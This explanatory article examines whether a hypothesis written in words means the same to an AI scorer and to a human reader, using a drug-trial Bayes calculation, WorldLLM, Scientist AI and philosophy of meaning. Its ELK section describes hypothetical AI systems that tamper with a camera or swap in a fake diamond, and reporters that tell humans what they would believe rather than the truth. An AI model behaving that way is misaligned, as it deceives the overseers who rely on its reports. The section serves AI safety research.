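# Checking that a hypothesis written in words means the same to an AI system and to its reader

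## How an AI system scores a hypothesis written in words

A hypothesis is a claim that evidence can make more or less probable. Statisticians mostly write hypotheses as equations or parameter values, because calculations need something exact. With a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a program can now write a hypothesis less exactly, as an ordinary sentence such as "the drug usually works", then compare it with evidence and report a probability. This is appealing largely because people who could not follow an equation can understand the sentence.

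The probability an AI system assigns to a hypothesis applies to the system's interpretation of the sentence. A doctor who sees "the drug usually works: 71 per cent" applies the figure to her own interpretation of the words. If the two interpretations differ, the report can mislead her even if the arithmetic is correct.

A generator, usually a language model, writes the hypothesis. A scorer, which may be the same model with a different prompt, works out how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. The reader relies on the resulting probability. All three need a reading of the hypothesis, a definite interpretation that determines the situations in which it is true. Because they share only the words, their readings may differ. The difference between the scorer's reading and the reader's is the meaning gap.

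### Prior, likelihood, posterior and Bayes factor

The calculation is old and simple. Suppose 20 patients take a drug and 14 recover. One exact hypothesis is that each patient has a 0.7 chance of recovery, and another is that each has a 0.5 chance.

The prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Here both start at 0.5. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. When patients recover independently of one another, the chance of exactly 14 recoveries in 20 is

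38,760 × p¹⁴ × (1 − p)⁶

where p is the success rate and 38,760 is the number of ways to pick which 14 patients recover. A rate of 0.7 gives 0.192 and a rate of 0.5 gives 0.0370. Neither figure is the probability that a hypothesis is true. Both are small because 21 different counts were possible, from 0 to 20, and no single count is very probable.

Dividing the likelihood under the first hypothesis by the likelihood under the second gives the Bayes factor, here 0.192 / 0.0370, or about 5.2. The evidence is therefore about 5.2 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. A Bayes factor above 1 favours the first hypothesis, and one below 1 favours the second.

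Bayes' rule then combines the evidence with the starting point:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. Someone who starts with even odds (1) ends at odds of 5.2, which is a probability of 5.2 / (1 + 5.2) = 0.84. This is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. A sceptic who starts with a probability of one in ten (odds of 1 to 9) ends at odds of about 0.58, or a probability of 0.37, though she agrees entirely with the first person about what the trial showed. When results come in from another 20 patients, both people can use their old posteriors as their new priors and repeat the calculation.

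Many hypotheses cover a range of rates. The likelihood of such a hypothesis is the average of the likelihoods at each rate in the range, weighted by how probable each rate would be if the hypothesis were true. When the hypothesis is written in words, someone or something has to choose the range and the weights.

### From a sentence to a number

The formula above needs a value of p, and a sentence does not supply one. Systems get across in one of three ways.

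One way to score a hypothesis is to use the probabilities that a language model already computes. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. The scorer's prompt contains the hypothesis and a description of the situation, followed by a sentence describing what happened. Multiplying the probabilities of that last sentence's tokens gives a number used as the likelihood of what happened under the hypothesis. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities because the products become tiny.

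Another way to score a hypothesis is to ask a model about it directly and use the probability it returns. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from the Montreal research non-profit LawZero, gives a hypothetical example in which a model receives the sentence "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05. This is the probability that the sentence is true, whereas LawZero describes token probabilities as the likelihood of continuing a text in one way or another.

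A direct question can ask for the likelihood ("if the drug usually works, how probable are 14 recoveries in 20?") or the posterior ("given 14 recoveries in 20, how probable is it that the drug usually works?"). Asking for the posterior is convenient, but the answer combines the prior, the likelihood and the reading of "usually" in one number. Asking for the parts separately at least lets someone check whether they are consistent under Bayes' rule.

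The remaining way to score a hypothesis is to translate it into program code and run the code. A person can then inspect the line that sets the range chosen for "usually".

### WorldLLM: one model proposes, another scores

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses token probabilities throughout. The system has to predict, in words, what each action in a small text game will change. The player walks among water, seeds and baby animals, picks things up and releases them onto one another. Water turns a seed into a grown plant, one grown plant turns a baby cow into a cow, and a baby elephant needs two plants to grow up.

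The Scientist, which generates hypotheses, and the Statistician, which scores them, are the same model, Phi-3-mini, with different prompts. The Scientist's prompt contains recent experiences from the game, the current rules, the cases that those rules predicted worst, and an instruction to write "easily understandable and concise" hypotheses. The Statistician's prompt describes the game, gives the proposed rules after the words "You know that", adds the state and the action, and ends just before the resulting change. The score of a set of rules is the sum of the log-probabilities that the Statistician gives to the changes that occurred. A third component, the Experimenter, plays the game to collect new cases, and some versions of it earn a reward for finding cases that the current rules predict badly.

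The procedure for accepting rules is essentially Bayesian updating. Levy and colleagues give every possible set of rules the same prior, so only the likelihoods matter, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of a Bayes factor. The system adopts new rules if they make the observed changes more probable than the old rules did. It also sometimes adopts rules that make the changes less probable, so that the search doesn't stop at the first tolerable answer. For example, it has a one in three chance of adopting rules under which the evidence is a third as probable. The search runs for 400 rounds, each with 150 new cases and five new proposals.

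Rules in the prompt improved the model's predictions a good deal. Without rules, the true outcome of watering a seed was never among the model's three most probable valid sentences. It was in the top three 94 per cent of the time with rules drawn from experiences in the same mix as the test, and 74 per cent with rules drawn from experiences gathered by a curiosity-driven Experimenter. (The test set has only 12 such cases, and three for the large animals.) But on picking up a single object, the model's score fell from 100 per cent without rules to 67 per cent with the rules from the curiosity-driven Experimenter.

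The accepted sentences are more useful than the scores for learning what the rules mean. One set includes a rule that giving water to "an animal's seed" produces the animal. The game has no animal seeds, and its animals grow by eating plants. The same set mentions bears, mice and wolves, which are not in the game. A person would call these rules false or confused, but the Statistician scored them well enough for the system to keep them.

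A false rule can score well partly because its wording matches the sentences it is used to predict. In cases of watering a seed, Levy and colleagues found that the rules had raised the probability of every possible outcome sentence, including the wrong ones, while the right one remained the most probable. A rule that contains the phrase "The objects transform into" makes sentences of that form more probable, regardless of the rest of its content. The researchers then reworded the game's messages without changing its mechanics, so that "The objects transform into the carrot" became "The carrot results from combining the objects". Accuracy on every kind of growth fell to zero for all the rule sets, although a human reader would have found the rules as true and useful as before.

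The researchers attribute some of this to the limits of Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024. A stronger generator would probably write more sensible rules, but the acceptance test would still measure how well a string of words helps another model predict text. The researchers say they set out to produce theories that improve the model's predictions "instead of producing correct theories". They contrast their method with earlier systems that write theories as programs, which a computer can run, comparing the output with what happened.

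### Scientist AI: a variable for every sentence

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who leads LawZero's research, has proposed a much more ambitious system that relies entirely on sentences. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. For safety, they want a powerful system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and they think a system that only estimates probabilities can do this.

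The 2025 design combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior times its likelihood, as in the drug trial. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down, so a theory that takes ten more bits is 1,024 times less probable before any data arrive. When theories give different answers to a question, the machine is supposed to blend the answers by weight rather than rely on one theory.

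Bengio and colleagues also identify the weakness that showed up in the text game. A language model may give very different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event, such as "In your inventory, there is the water" and "you are carrying water". The researchers want the probability of the event rather than of its description, so they work with statements that are true or false and ask for the probability that each is true. This is meant to separate what happened from the words used to describe it.

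Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, put this into mathematical form. They start from a vast list of statements in natural language, mathematics or code, and give each statement s a variable that equals 1 if s is true and 0 if it is false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" names one such variable. "Hello!" does not qualify, because it asserts nothing, and neither does "Red is the best color", though "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" does. A prior P₀ covers the variables together with the possible causal models that link them. Conditioning on a dataset Dₙ gives the posterior:

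Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

A neural network called the Predictor learns to approximate the probability that statement y is true, given the data and the truth of statement x. If x is "the drug usually works" and y is the trial result, this probability is a likelihood. Swapping x and y gives a posterior. A second component, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements that bear on the question. The Predictor evaluates these too, and the system averages over several sets of them.

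Much of the training data consists of things people have said, so the design records "someone claimed X" separately from "X". The Predictor therefore has to assign probabilities to many statements whose truth no one has ever observed, and these statements need a clear meaning. In a conventional statistical model, a variable gets its meaning from labelled examples; "recovered", for example, means whatever the clinic entered in that column. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explained that each of his variables instead gets its meaning from the text that describes it. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has learned.) The system can then handle properties of the world that it has never seen, as long as language can express them and the model generalises from the sentences it knows.

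That is a strong assumption, as its proponents acknowledge. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio picked the possibility that the meaning of these variables drifts. He said he had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues grant that skill with language does not guarantee that a statement has its intended meaning inside the system, but they expect the many observations the statement must fit to keep that meaning in place. The paper gives requirements for such a system and proofs under stated assumptions, but it does not describe a finished system.

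"The drug usually works" makes a claim about the world, but it fits this scheme poorly. The variable must be 0 or 1, and the sentence doesn't give the success rate at which it should switch.

### The drug that "usually" works

The same trial, with 14 successes in 20, is now used to compare the hypothesis "the drug usually works" with the rival hypothesis that the success rate is exactly 0.5. The rival's likelihood is still 0.0370.

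Suppose first that the scorer takes "usually" to mean more often than not, with the success rate equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The likelihood is the average of 38,760 × p¹⁴ × (1 − p)⁶ over that range. An average over a range is the area under the curve divided by the width of the range. The area under the whole curve, from 0 to 1, is exactly 1/21, or 0.0476, because if every success rate were equally likely then all 21 possible counts would be equally likely too. Of that area, 96.08 per cent lies above 0.5. The width is 0.5, so the likelihood is

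0.9608 × 0.0476 / 0.5 = 0.0915

Now suppose the doctor who receives the report would only say "usually" of a drug that works at least four times in five. On her reading the rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1. Only 10.85 per cent of the area lies above 0.8, and the width is 0.2:

0.1085 × 0.0476 / 0.2 = 0.0258

Dividing each figure by the rival's 0.0370 gives the Bayes factors, and even prior odds turn these into posteriors.

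| What "usually" means | Likelihood of 14 in 20 | Bayes factor against a rate of 0.5 | Posterior from even prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate spread evenly over 0.5 to 1 | 0.0915 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| A rate spread evenly over 0.8 to 1 | 0.0258 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

The results from the same 20 patients support the hypothesis on one reading of the sentence and count against it on the other. The doctor sees 0.71 and becomes more confident that the drug works at least four times in five. On her own reading, her confidence should have fallen from 0.5 to 0.41.

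A result of 14 successes in 20 counts against a drug that "usually works" in the strict sense and favours a coin toss, even though the observed rate of 0.7 is closer to 0.8 than to 0.5, because the strict sense also covers much higher rates that fit the result badly. At a rate of exactly 0.8, the result has a likelihood of 0.109, about three times its likelihood under a coin toss. At 0.9 this drops to 0.009, and at 0.95 to 0.0003, because a drug that good hardly ever fails six times in 20. The strict reading gives equal weight to every rate in its range, so the high rates pull the average down. The word "usually" does not imply equal weights. Someone who thought that most drugs of this kind succeed a little over 80 per cent of the time would put more weight on the lower end of the range and get a higher likelihood.

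A small difference between the two readings can change the verdict. If the range starts at 0.75, the Bayes factor is about 1.3 and the trial still favours the hypothesis. If it starts at about 0.775, the Bayes factor falls to 1 and the trial no longer favours the hypothesis. Two people could discuss the drug at length without noticing that they disagree about whether 77 or 80 per cent is enough.

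A larger trial can hide the problem without removing it. With 140 successes in 200 patients, the same proportion as before, the Bayes factor is over two million on the loose reading and still well over a thousand on the strict one, so both posteriors round to 1.00. The rival now explains the data so badly that either version of the hypothesis easily beats it, and a Bayes factor only compares the hypotheses it is given. The doctor would be almost certain that the drug works at least 80 per cent of the time, after a trial in which it worked 70 per cent of the time. Comparing her posterior with the scorer's would not reveal that they read the hypothesis differently, because the two figures would be practically identical.

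## Deciding what counts as the same meaning

The doctor and the scorer interpreted "usually" differently, so their posteriors differed noticeably after a trial of 20 patients, but not after a trial of 200. Two readings can match by one standard and differ by another, so anyone checking whether they mean the same has to choose what to compare.

### Verdicts on cases

The easiest check is to list some cases, ask the scorer and the reader whether the sentence is true of each, and count the disagreements. In logic, a sentence's extension is the set of cases it is true of, so this check tests whether the sentence has the same extension for the scorer and the reader among cases that exist.

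Philosophers' usual counterexample is the pair "has a heart" and "has kidneys". Suppose that every kind of animal with one organ also has the other. A scorer that took "has a heart" to mean "has kidneys" would misunderstand the phrase but never misclassify a species. Similarly, if every drug on the market worked in either fewer than half of patients or more than 80 per cent, the scorer and the doctor would agree about all of them, but they would disagree about a new drug that worked in 70 per cent.

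The checker can compare meanings by describing possible cases, such as an animal with a heart and no kidneys or a drug that nobody has made, and asking whether the hypothesis holds in each. Some of these cases are real, since a dialysis patient whose kidneys have both been removed still has a heart. Even a complete list of possible cases cannot separate sentences that are true in exactly the same cases. In plane geometry, a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but a scorer that has not connected the two facts may give the two descriptions different probabilities after the same measurements.

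### The gap in likelihood

A reader who relies on a posterior needs to know how far the difference in readings moves the number. For a hypothesis h and evidence E, the gap in likelihood is

gap(E) = ln P(E | h on the scorer's reading) − ln P(E | h on the reader's reading)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is the nat. A gap of zero means that the evidence is equally probable on both readings. For 14 successes in 20, with one more digit than before, the gap is ln(0.09151 / 0.02584), or about 1.26 nats. The result is about 3.5 times as probable on the scorer's reading as on the doctor's.

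Logarithms are convenient here because the rival hypothesis and the prior cancel. Both Bayes factors divide by the same rival likelihood, so the gap is also the difference between their logarithms, and it equals the difference between the two posteriors in log odds whatever prior the two parties share. The difference between the posterior probabilities depends heavily on the prior. From even odds, the posteriors are 0.71 and 0.41. From a prior of one in a hundred, they are 0.024 and 0.007, which looks harmless, but the gap is still 1.26 nats.

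In the larger trial, with 140 successes in 200 patients, both posteriors round to 1.00, but there is still a gap of about 7.1 nats, a factor of more than 1,200.

It does depend on the evidence. With the same two readings, other results in 20 patients give other gaps:

| Successes in 20 | Probability on the scorer's reading, as a multiple of the doctor's | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 206 | 5.33 |
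| 12 | 22 | 3.11 |
| 14 | 3.5 | 1.26 |
| 16 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| 18 | 0.49 | −0.72 |
| 20 | 0.40 | −0.91 |

A checker who tested only 16 successes would conclude that the two parties meant the same thing. It is safer to compute the gap for every possible result and report the largest, or an average. The average is 1.31 nats if each result is weighted by its probability on the scorer's reading, and 0.52 nats on the doctor's. The doctor's figure is lower because she expects mostly high counts, where the readings differ less. Statisticians call this kind of average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a checker who reports one has to state which reading supplied the weights.

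People who agree completely about a word can still assign different likelihoods. Two doctors who both reserve "usually" for rates of at least 0.8 would give the same verdict on every possible drug, but they may hold different beliefs about which rates are common. If one thinks all rates from 0.8 to 1 are equally probable and the other thinks nearly every such drug sits just above 0.8, their likelihoods for 14 in 20 are 0.026 and close to 0.109. That gap of up to 1.44 nats is larger than the gap between the scorer and the first doctor. A checker who finds a large gap should therefore also collect verdicts, to learn whether the threshold or the weights given to different rates produced it.

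Likelihoods also miss some differences in meaning. If a scorer is certain that hearts and kidneys always occur together, then any evidence, such as a blood test or an X-ray, is equally probable given "has a heart" and given "has kidneys".

### Inferences, and the beliefs of a listener

"It has a heart" implies that the animal has an organ that pumps blood, while "it has kidneys" implies that it has one that filters blood. To test for differences like this, a checker can give the scorer and the reader a list of further sentences and ask which ones the hypothesis supports. This catches misunderstandings that verdicts miss, but requiring identical answers would be too strict. A cardiologist draws many more conclusions from "has a heart" than her patient does, yet few people would say that they mean different things by it. The checker therefore has to decide which inferences matter. For the drug,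 one might be whether to keep a second treatment ready.

Another approach is to compare what messages lead a listener to believe. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) used it to interpret small neural networks that had learned to play cooperative games by sending each other lists of numbers whose meaning nobody knew. The paper treats a list of numbers and an English phrase as having the same meaning if they produce the same belief about the world in a listener.

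The calculation is another use of Bayes' rule. The listener knows her own situation x and receives message z. Her belief β(z, x) is a probability for each situation the speaker might be in, given how often speakers in that situation send z. The quality of a translation from z to z′ is then

q(z, z′) = average over contexts of Σ β(z, x) × ln[β(z, x) / β(z′, x)]

where the sum runs over the speaker's possible situations and the average covers the contexts in which people or networks are likely to use the messages. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, applied to beliefs. It is zero when the two messages always produce the same belief, and the best translation is the phrase with the lowest q.

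Andreas and colleagues considered and rejected a simpler standard, that two messages match if they make the listener do the same thing. In their example, one language has a name for each of three shapes, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked large or small according to the shape's size. For a hexagon, "many" gives the listener a more accurate belief, but only "few" makes the listener pull the right lever. A translator who cared only about behaviour would therefore say "few", which is false. By the same standard, a hypothesis would count as well understood whenever a doctor prescribed the right drug, even if she did so because of a mistake.

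A close match in beliefs does limit how much a listener can lose by acting on a translation. If q is at most D, and rewards run from 0 to 1, a listener who acts sensibly on the translation loses at most √(2D) in expected reward. To keep that loss below 0.1, D has to be 0.005 or less. The word "usually" far exceeds this limit in both directions. When the scorer uses it to mean any rate above 0.5 and a doctor hears "at least 0.8", q is infinite, because she has ruled out rates that the scorer still considers possible. When the doctor uses it and the scorer hears it, q is ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats. The bound is then 1.35, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't be more than 1.

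The method worked well for naming colours and birds but poorly for a driving game. In that game, a simulated human read the translated messages and had to pick the speaker's true situation out of two. It was right 57 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The simulated human agreed with real people on 77 per cent of driving judgements. These were small networks built for games, and a system that writes hypotheses in English doesn't need such a dictionary. The standard still applies to that system, because the scorer and the reader can form different beliefs from the same sentence.

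| What the checker compares | What this can miss | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on actual cases | Readings that differ only outside the list | Sorting a fixed collection, such as existing records |
| Verdicts on possible cases | Different weights inside the same range | Applying the hypothesis to new cases |
| Likelihoods | Readings that the available evidence never separates | Relying on a Bayes factor or a posterior |
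| Inferences to other sentences | Differences in conclusions nobody listed | Using the hypothesis as a premise in a plan |
| Beliefs produced in a listener | Contexts left out of the average | Informing someone who will decide for herself |

The doctor who receives "71 per cent" relies on a posterior probability, so the likelihoods matter most for her. Verdicts on possible drugs help to explain those likelihoods.

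### Why finite agreement does not settle a meaning

All of these checks test only a sample of the possible cases. If there are 1,000 cases and the checker tests 100, perfect agreement on those 100 still leaves 2⁹⁰⁰ possible ways of answering yes or no to the rest. Most are absurd, but the 100 answers do not show which ones. Three twentieth-century philosophers based arguments about meaning on this problem.

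W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life". Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others, so pointing cannot distinguish them. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as before, but she would first have to translate "same", and a suitable translation of "same" can make the answer fit any of these meanings.

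Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore give those observations the same likelihood, and the gap between them is zero for all the evidence so far. They still disagree about every emerald first examined after the date.

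Saul Kripke, developing ideas of Wittgenstein's, applied the doubt to the speaker's own words. He defined "quus" as an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 has given answers that fit both "plus" and "quus". Kripke asked what makes it true that she meant "plus", and argued that neither her past answers nor anything in her mind could settle it. A checker can leave that question open, but still has the problem that past answers fit many rules.

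Readings like these are more plausible in a machine than in a person. A scorer might treat "usually" as "more than half the time" in reports phrased like its training data and as something else in other reports. Levy and colleagues' rules failed this way when the researchers reworded the game's messages.

### A model that predicts what a person would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a version of this problem that matters for scoring hypotheses. In its example, an imaginary system called the SmartVault guards a diamond. A model predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or interferes with the camera, could produce an excellent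 video.

The obvious remedy is for the model's developers to add a component, the reporter, that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on easy cases, where people can see what happened, and hope that it will also answer truthfully in hard ones.

At least two reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts what the model has worked out, perhaps a record of what is at every position in space, into terms people use, such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. On the easy cases they give identical answers, so they get the same training score. When the camera shows a fake diamond good enough to fool anyone, and the question is whether the real one is in the vault, the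 direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies them.

To the person reading the answers, the two reporters differ in how they interpret a sentence. One treats "the diamond is on the pedestal" as a claim about the diamond, and the other as a claim about what an observer would say. The model may understand the word "diamond" perfectly well. Christiano and colleagues consider only failures where it does and where the answer is clearly wrong, setting borderline cases aside. A hypothesis such as "the drug usually works" is also vague, which adds a problem they don't address.

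Better training data did not solve the problem in their analysis. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results correctly because she knows what she did. But a reporter that reasoned as well as possible with human concepts would detect her tricks and answer correctly in training, then fail on a trick that depended on physics unknown to humans. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but that might take far more computation than training the vault did. People could instead adopt whatever set of concepts predicts the videos best, but that set might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so nobody could use it to label the answers. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch.

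Another approach is to reward features that the right reporter is likely to have. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since the answers of a reporter that draws on what the model knows should depend on things an observer cannot see. But a bad reporter can also vary its answers by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video.

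Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a general version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make one in some other conditions. If training does not favor any of the systems that perform optimally in all the training conditions, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of reporting its own best guess. If the evaluator does make errors during training, and they follow a pattern the system can learn, every system that performs optimally in training will simulate the evaluator. The researchers note that the results also cover systems without goals, such as the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose.

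The theorem for a perfect evaluator shows that training can go wrong, but it does not estimate how often real training does. Nor does it rule out methods that favor one kind of system over another, for example by examining a system's internal workings. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system share the same variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. This makes the result more worrying in one respect, because it holds even when there is no disagreement about words.

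### Natural properties and shared concepts

David Lewis replied to puzzles like "grue" that some properties are more natural than others. Being green or having a certain mass marks a real similarity between things, while being grue groups things that have little in common. On his view, a word refers to the most natural of the properties that fit the way people use it. "Plus" is therefore preferred to "quus", and "rabbit" to "attached part of a rabbit", without further testing.

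This probably explains a good deal about why people understand each other, but it helps a checker less. A network's training need not favour the properties Lewis would call natural, and predicting what an observer would say may be easier to learn than translating the contents of an alien model. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample depends on such a case. Many useful words also don't mark a natural boundary. The doctor draws the line for "usually" at 0.8, though there is no case for calling that the natural threshold. There is some case for 0.5, since it separates more often than not from less often than not.

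*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a more precise reply. It starts from a point it credits to Quine, that models with very different internals can make the same predictions, and examines when the concepts of one model are certain to appear in the other. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but does not observe directly. In the paper's setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latents.

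Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common. The second, redundancy, is that X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out the latent's value. Temperature is the standard example. Two separated portions of a gas in equilibrium have only their temperature in common, and it can be measured from either one.

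If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob might use that also accounts for what X₁ and X₂ have in common. Her latent can be worked out from either part, so its value is among the things they share, and Bob's latent must determine it. The converse is also true. Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice can be sure that hers is a function of his only if it can be worked out from each part alone.

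The results hold approximately when the two conditions do. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two majorities nearly always match unless the coin is almost fair. Someone who has seen one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

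The drug trial has the same structure, with patients in place of flips. Given two large groups of patients, the success rate is close to a natural latent, so a doctor and a scorer who predict the same results must both have something equivalent to it. Both can then work out whether the rate is above 0.5 and whether it is above 0.8, but the theorem doesn't determine which of these "usually" means. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to find out which words go with which latents, and that natural latents do not always exist. The theorem also assumes that the two agents' predictions about the two parts agree exactly, which a checker would have to establish first.

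Bengio and colleagues have a related hope, that the data will keep each statement's meaning fixed, and they add that a misreading would take more bits to encode. They also ask for what they call semantic coverage, a weaker condition than sameness of meaning. It requires that the system not confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data deductively warrant excluding it.

### Agreement to a stated tolerance

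A checker can defend a claim of limited scope that states the standard of comparison, the range of cases and the permitted difference. An example is "For every possible result of a trial with 20 patients, the scorer's log-likelihood and the doctor's differ by no more than 0.1 nats." Their Bayes factors would then differ by about 10 per cent at most. This tolerance is strict. Suppose both treat all success rates above a threshold near 0.8 as equally likely. If their thresholds differ by more than about 0.6 of a percentage point, their log-likelihoods for a result of 14 successes differ by more than 0.1 nats.

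The claim that the AI system and the reader give the same verdicts is statistical. If the checker draws 60 cases at random from a collection and finds no disagreement, she can be 95 per cent confident that the two disagree on fewer than 5 per cent of the collection. She can add cases that look likely to cause disagreement, but she should count them separately because they are not a random sample.

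The range of cases must exclude any in which the reader could not tell whether the sentence is true. She would misjudge a convincing fake diamond, for example, and a scorer that agreed with her would pass the check by making the same mistake. A "grue"-like reading can also match the reader's on every case inside the range and differ just outside it. So if someone later applies the score to a trial of 2,000 patients, or to reports in a language the checker never tried, the checker needs new cases.

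## Finding out how human readers take the hypothesis

So far the reader has been a single doctor, but a report that says "the drug usually works" will probably reach many doctors. Some may set the threshold for "usually" at 0.5 and others at 0.8. To check whether the scorer interprets the sentence as doctors do, a checker must first find out how the doctors interpret it and how much they agree.

### Running the test

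The checker should ask the people who will act on the posterior, or others with the same training and language. If only cardiologists will see the report, a panel of online volunteers, however large, won't show how cardiologists read the hypothesis. If patients will see the report too, the checker needs a separate sample of patients.

For this hypothesis, a case is a description of an imaginary drug, such as "works in 70 of every 100 patients". The checker draws some cases at random from the kind of drugs the report covers and adds others close to those that a small pilot group disagreed about. She also includes a few obvious cases, because a reader who denies that a drug "usually works" when it cures everyone has probably stopped paying attention.

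Each reader answers yes or no to whether the sentence fits a case, then grades the fit from 0 to 100. Unlike a count of yeses, the grades distinguish a borderline case, where nearly everyone hesitates around 50, from one where half the readers are sure that the sentence fits and half are sure that it doesn't. Each reader should also see some cases twice, well apart. If she changes her answer, she is unsure or careless. If she repeats it and her colleagues keep giving the opposite one, they understand the sentence differently.

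Asking 50 readers is enough to estimate, to within about 14 percentage points, the share who say yes. Asking 200 narrows the margin to about 7 points.

Agreement here means the probability that two answers to the same case match. If a share p of readers says yes to a case, two readers picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A scorer that gives the more popular answer agrees with a random reader with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The shares in this table are invented to show the calculation.

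| Success rate of the drug | Doctors who say it "usually works" | Two random doctors agree | The more popular answer agrees with a random doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 82% | 90% |
| 60% | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Average | | 70% | 77% |

On this list, no scorer that gives one answer per drug can agree with the doctors more than 77 per cent of the time. A checker who demanded 90 per cent would therefore reject every such scorer. A scorer that reached 75 per cent would agree with a typical doctor more often than her colleagues do. The 77 per cent ceiling depends on the list as well as on the doctors, because adding borderline drugs lowers it.

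Some of this disagreement has little effect on the posterior. After 14 successes in 20, under the same assumptions as before, doctors with thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 get posteriors of 0.71, 0.72 and 0.66. They would disagree about many drugs, but one report would serve all three fairly well. But doctors with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 get posteriors of 0.41 and 0.04. The checker should therefore convert the readers' thresholds into posteriors before deciding how much their disagreement matters.

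### How much readers differ over ordinary words

*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people mean the same thing by plain nouns, which might be expected to cause less disagreement than a vague word like "usually". The study recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave each one a target, either an animal such as "finch" or an American politician. Participants saw 36 pairs of other animals or politicians and chose the one in each pair that was more similar to the target, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. They saw every pair twice, and each time they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with their choice.

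People repeated their own answer 88 per cent of the time. The researchers put agreement between different people at 50 per cent on average, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent depending on the word. By the formula above, two people choosing between two options agree at least about half the time in any large group, so 33 per cent cannot be a plain rate of agreement. It is safer to conclude only that people agreed with themselves much more than with each other, without relying on the exact difference.

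Marti and colleagues also used a statistical model to group people who gave similar answers. They assumed that two people with the same concept would still differ on 12 per cent of questions, so ordinary inconsistency should not have created extra groups. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. In a second experiment, 1,000 other people judged whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, and the number of groups was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

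These experiments measured what people associate with a word more than which things they apply it to. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin might still pick out the same birds as finches, and a hypothesis about how many finches live in a wood would then mean the same to both for most purposes. The participants' guesses about one another matter more to a checker. On average they expected about two-thirds of people to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did, and even when hardly anyone else gave the same answer. Their guesses rose only when real agreement was above about 80 per cent. So if a doctor assures the checker that all her colleagues read "usually" as she does, her assurance is weak evidence of how they read it.

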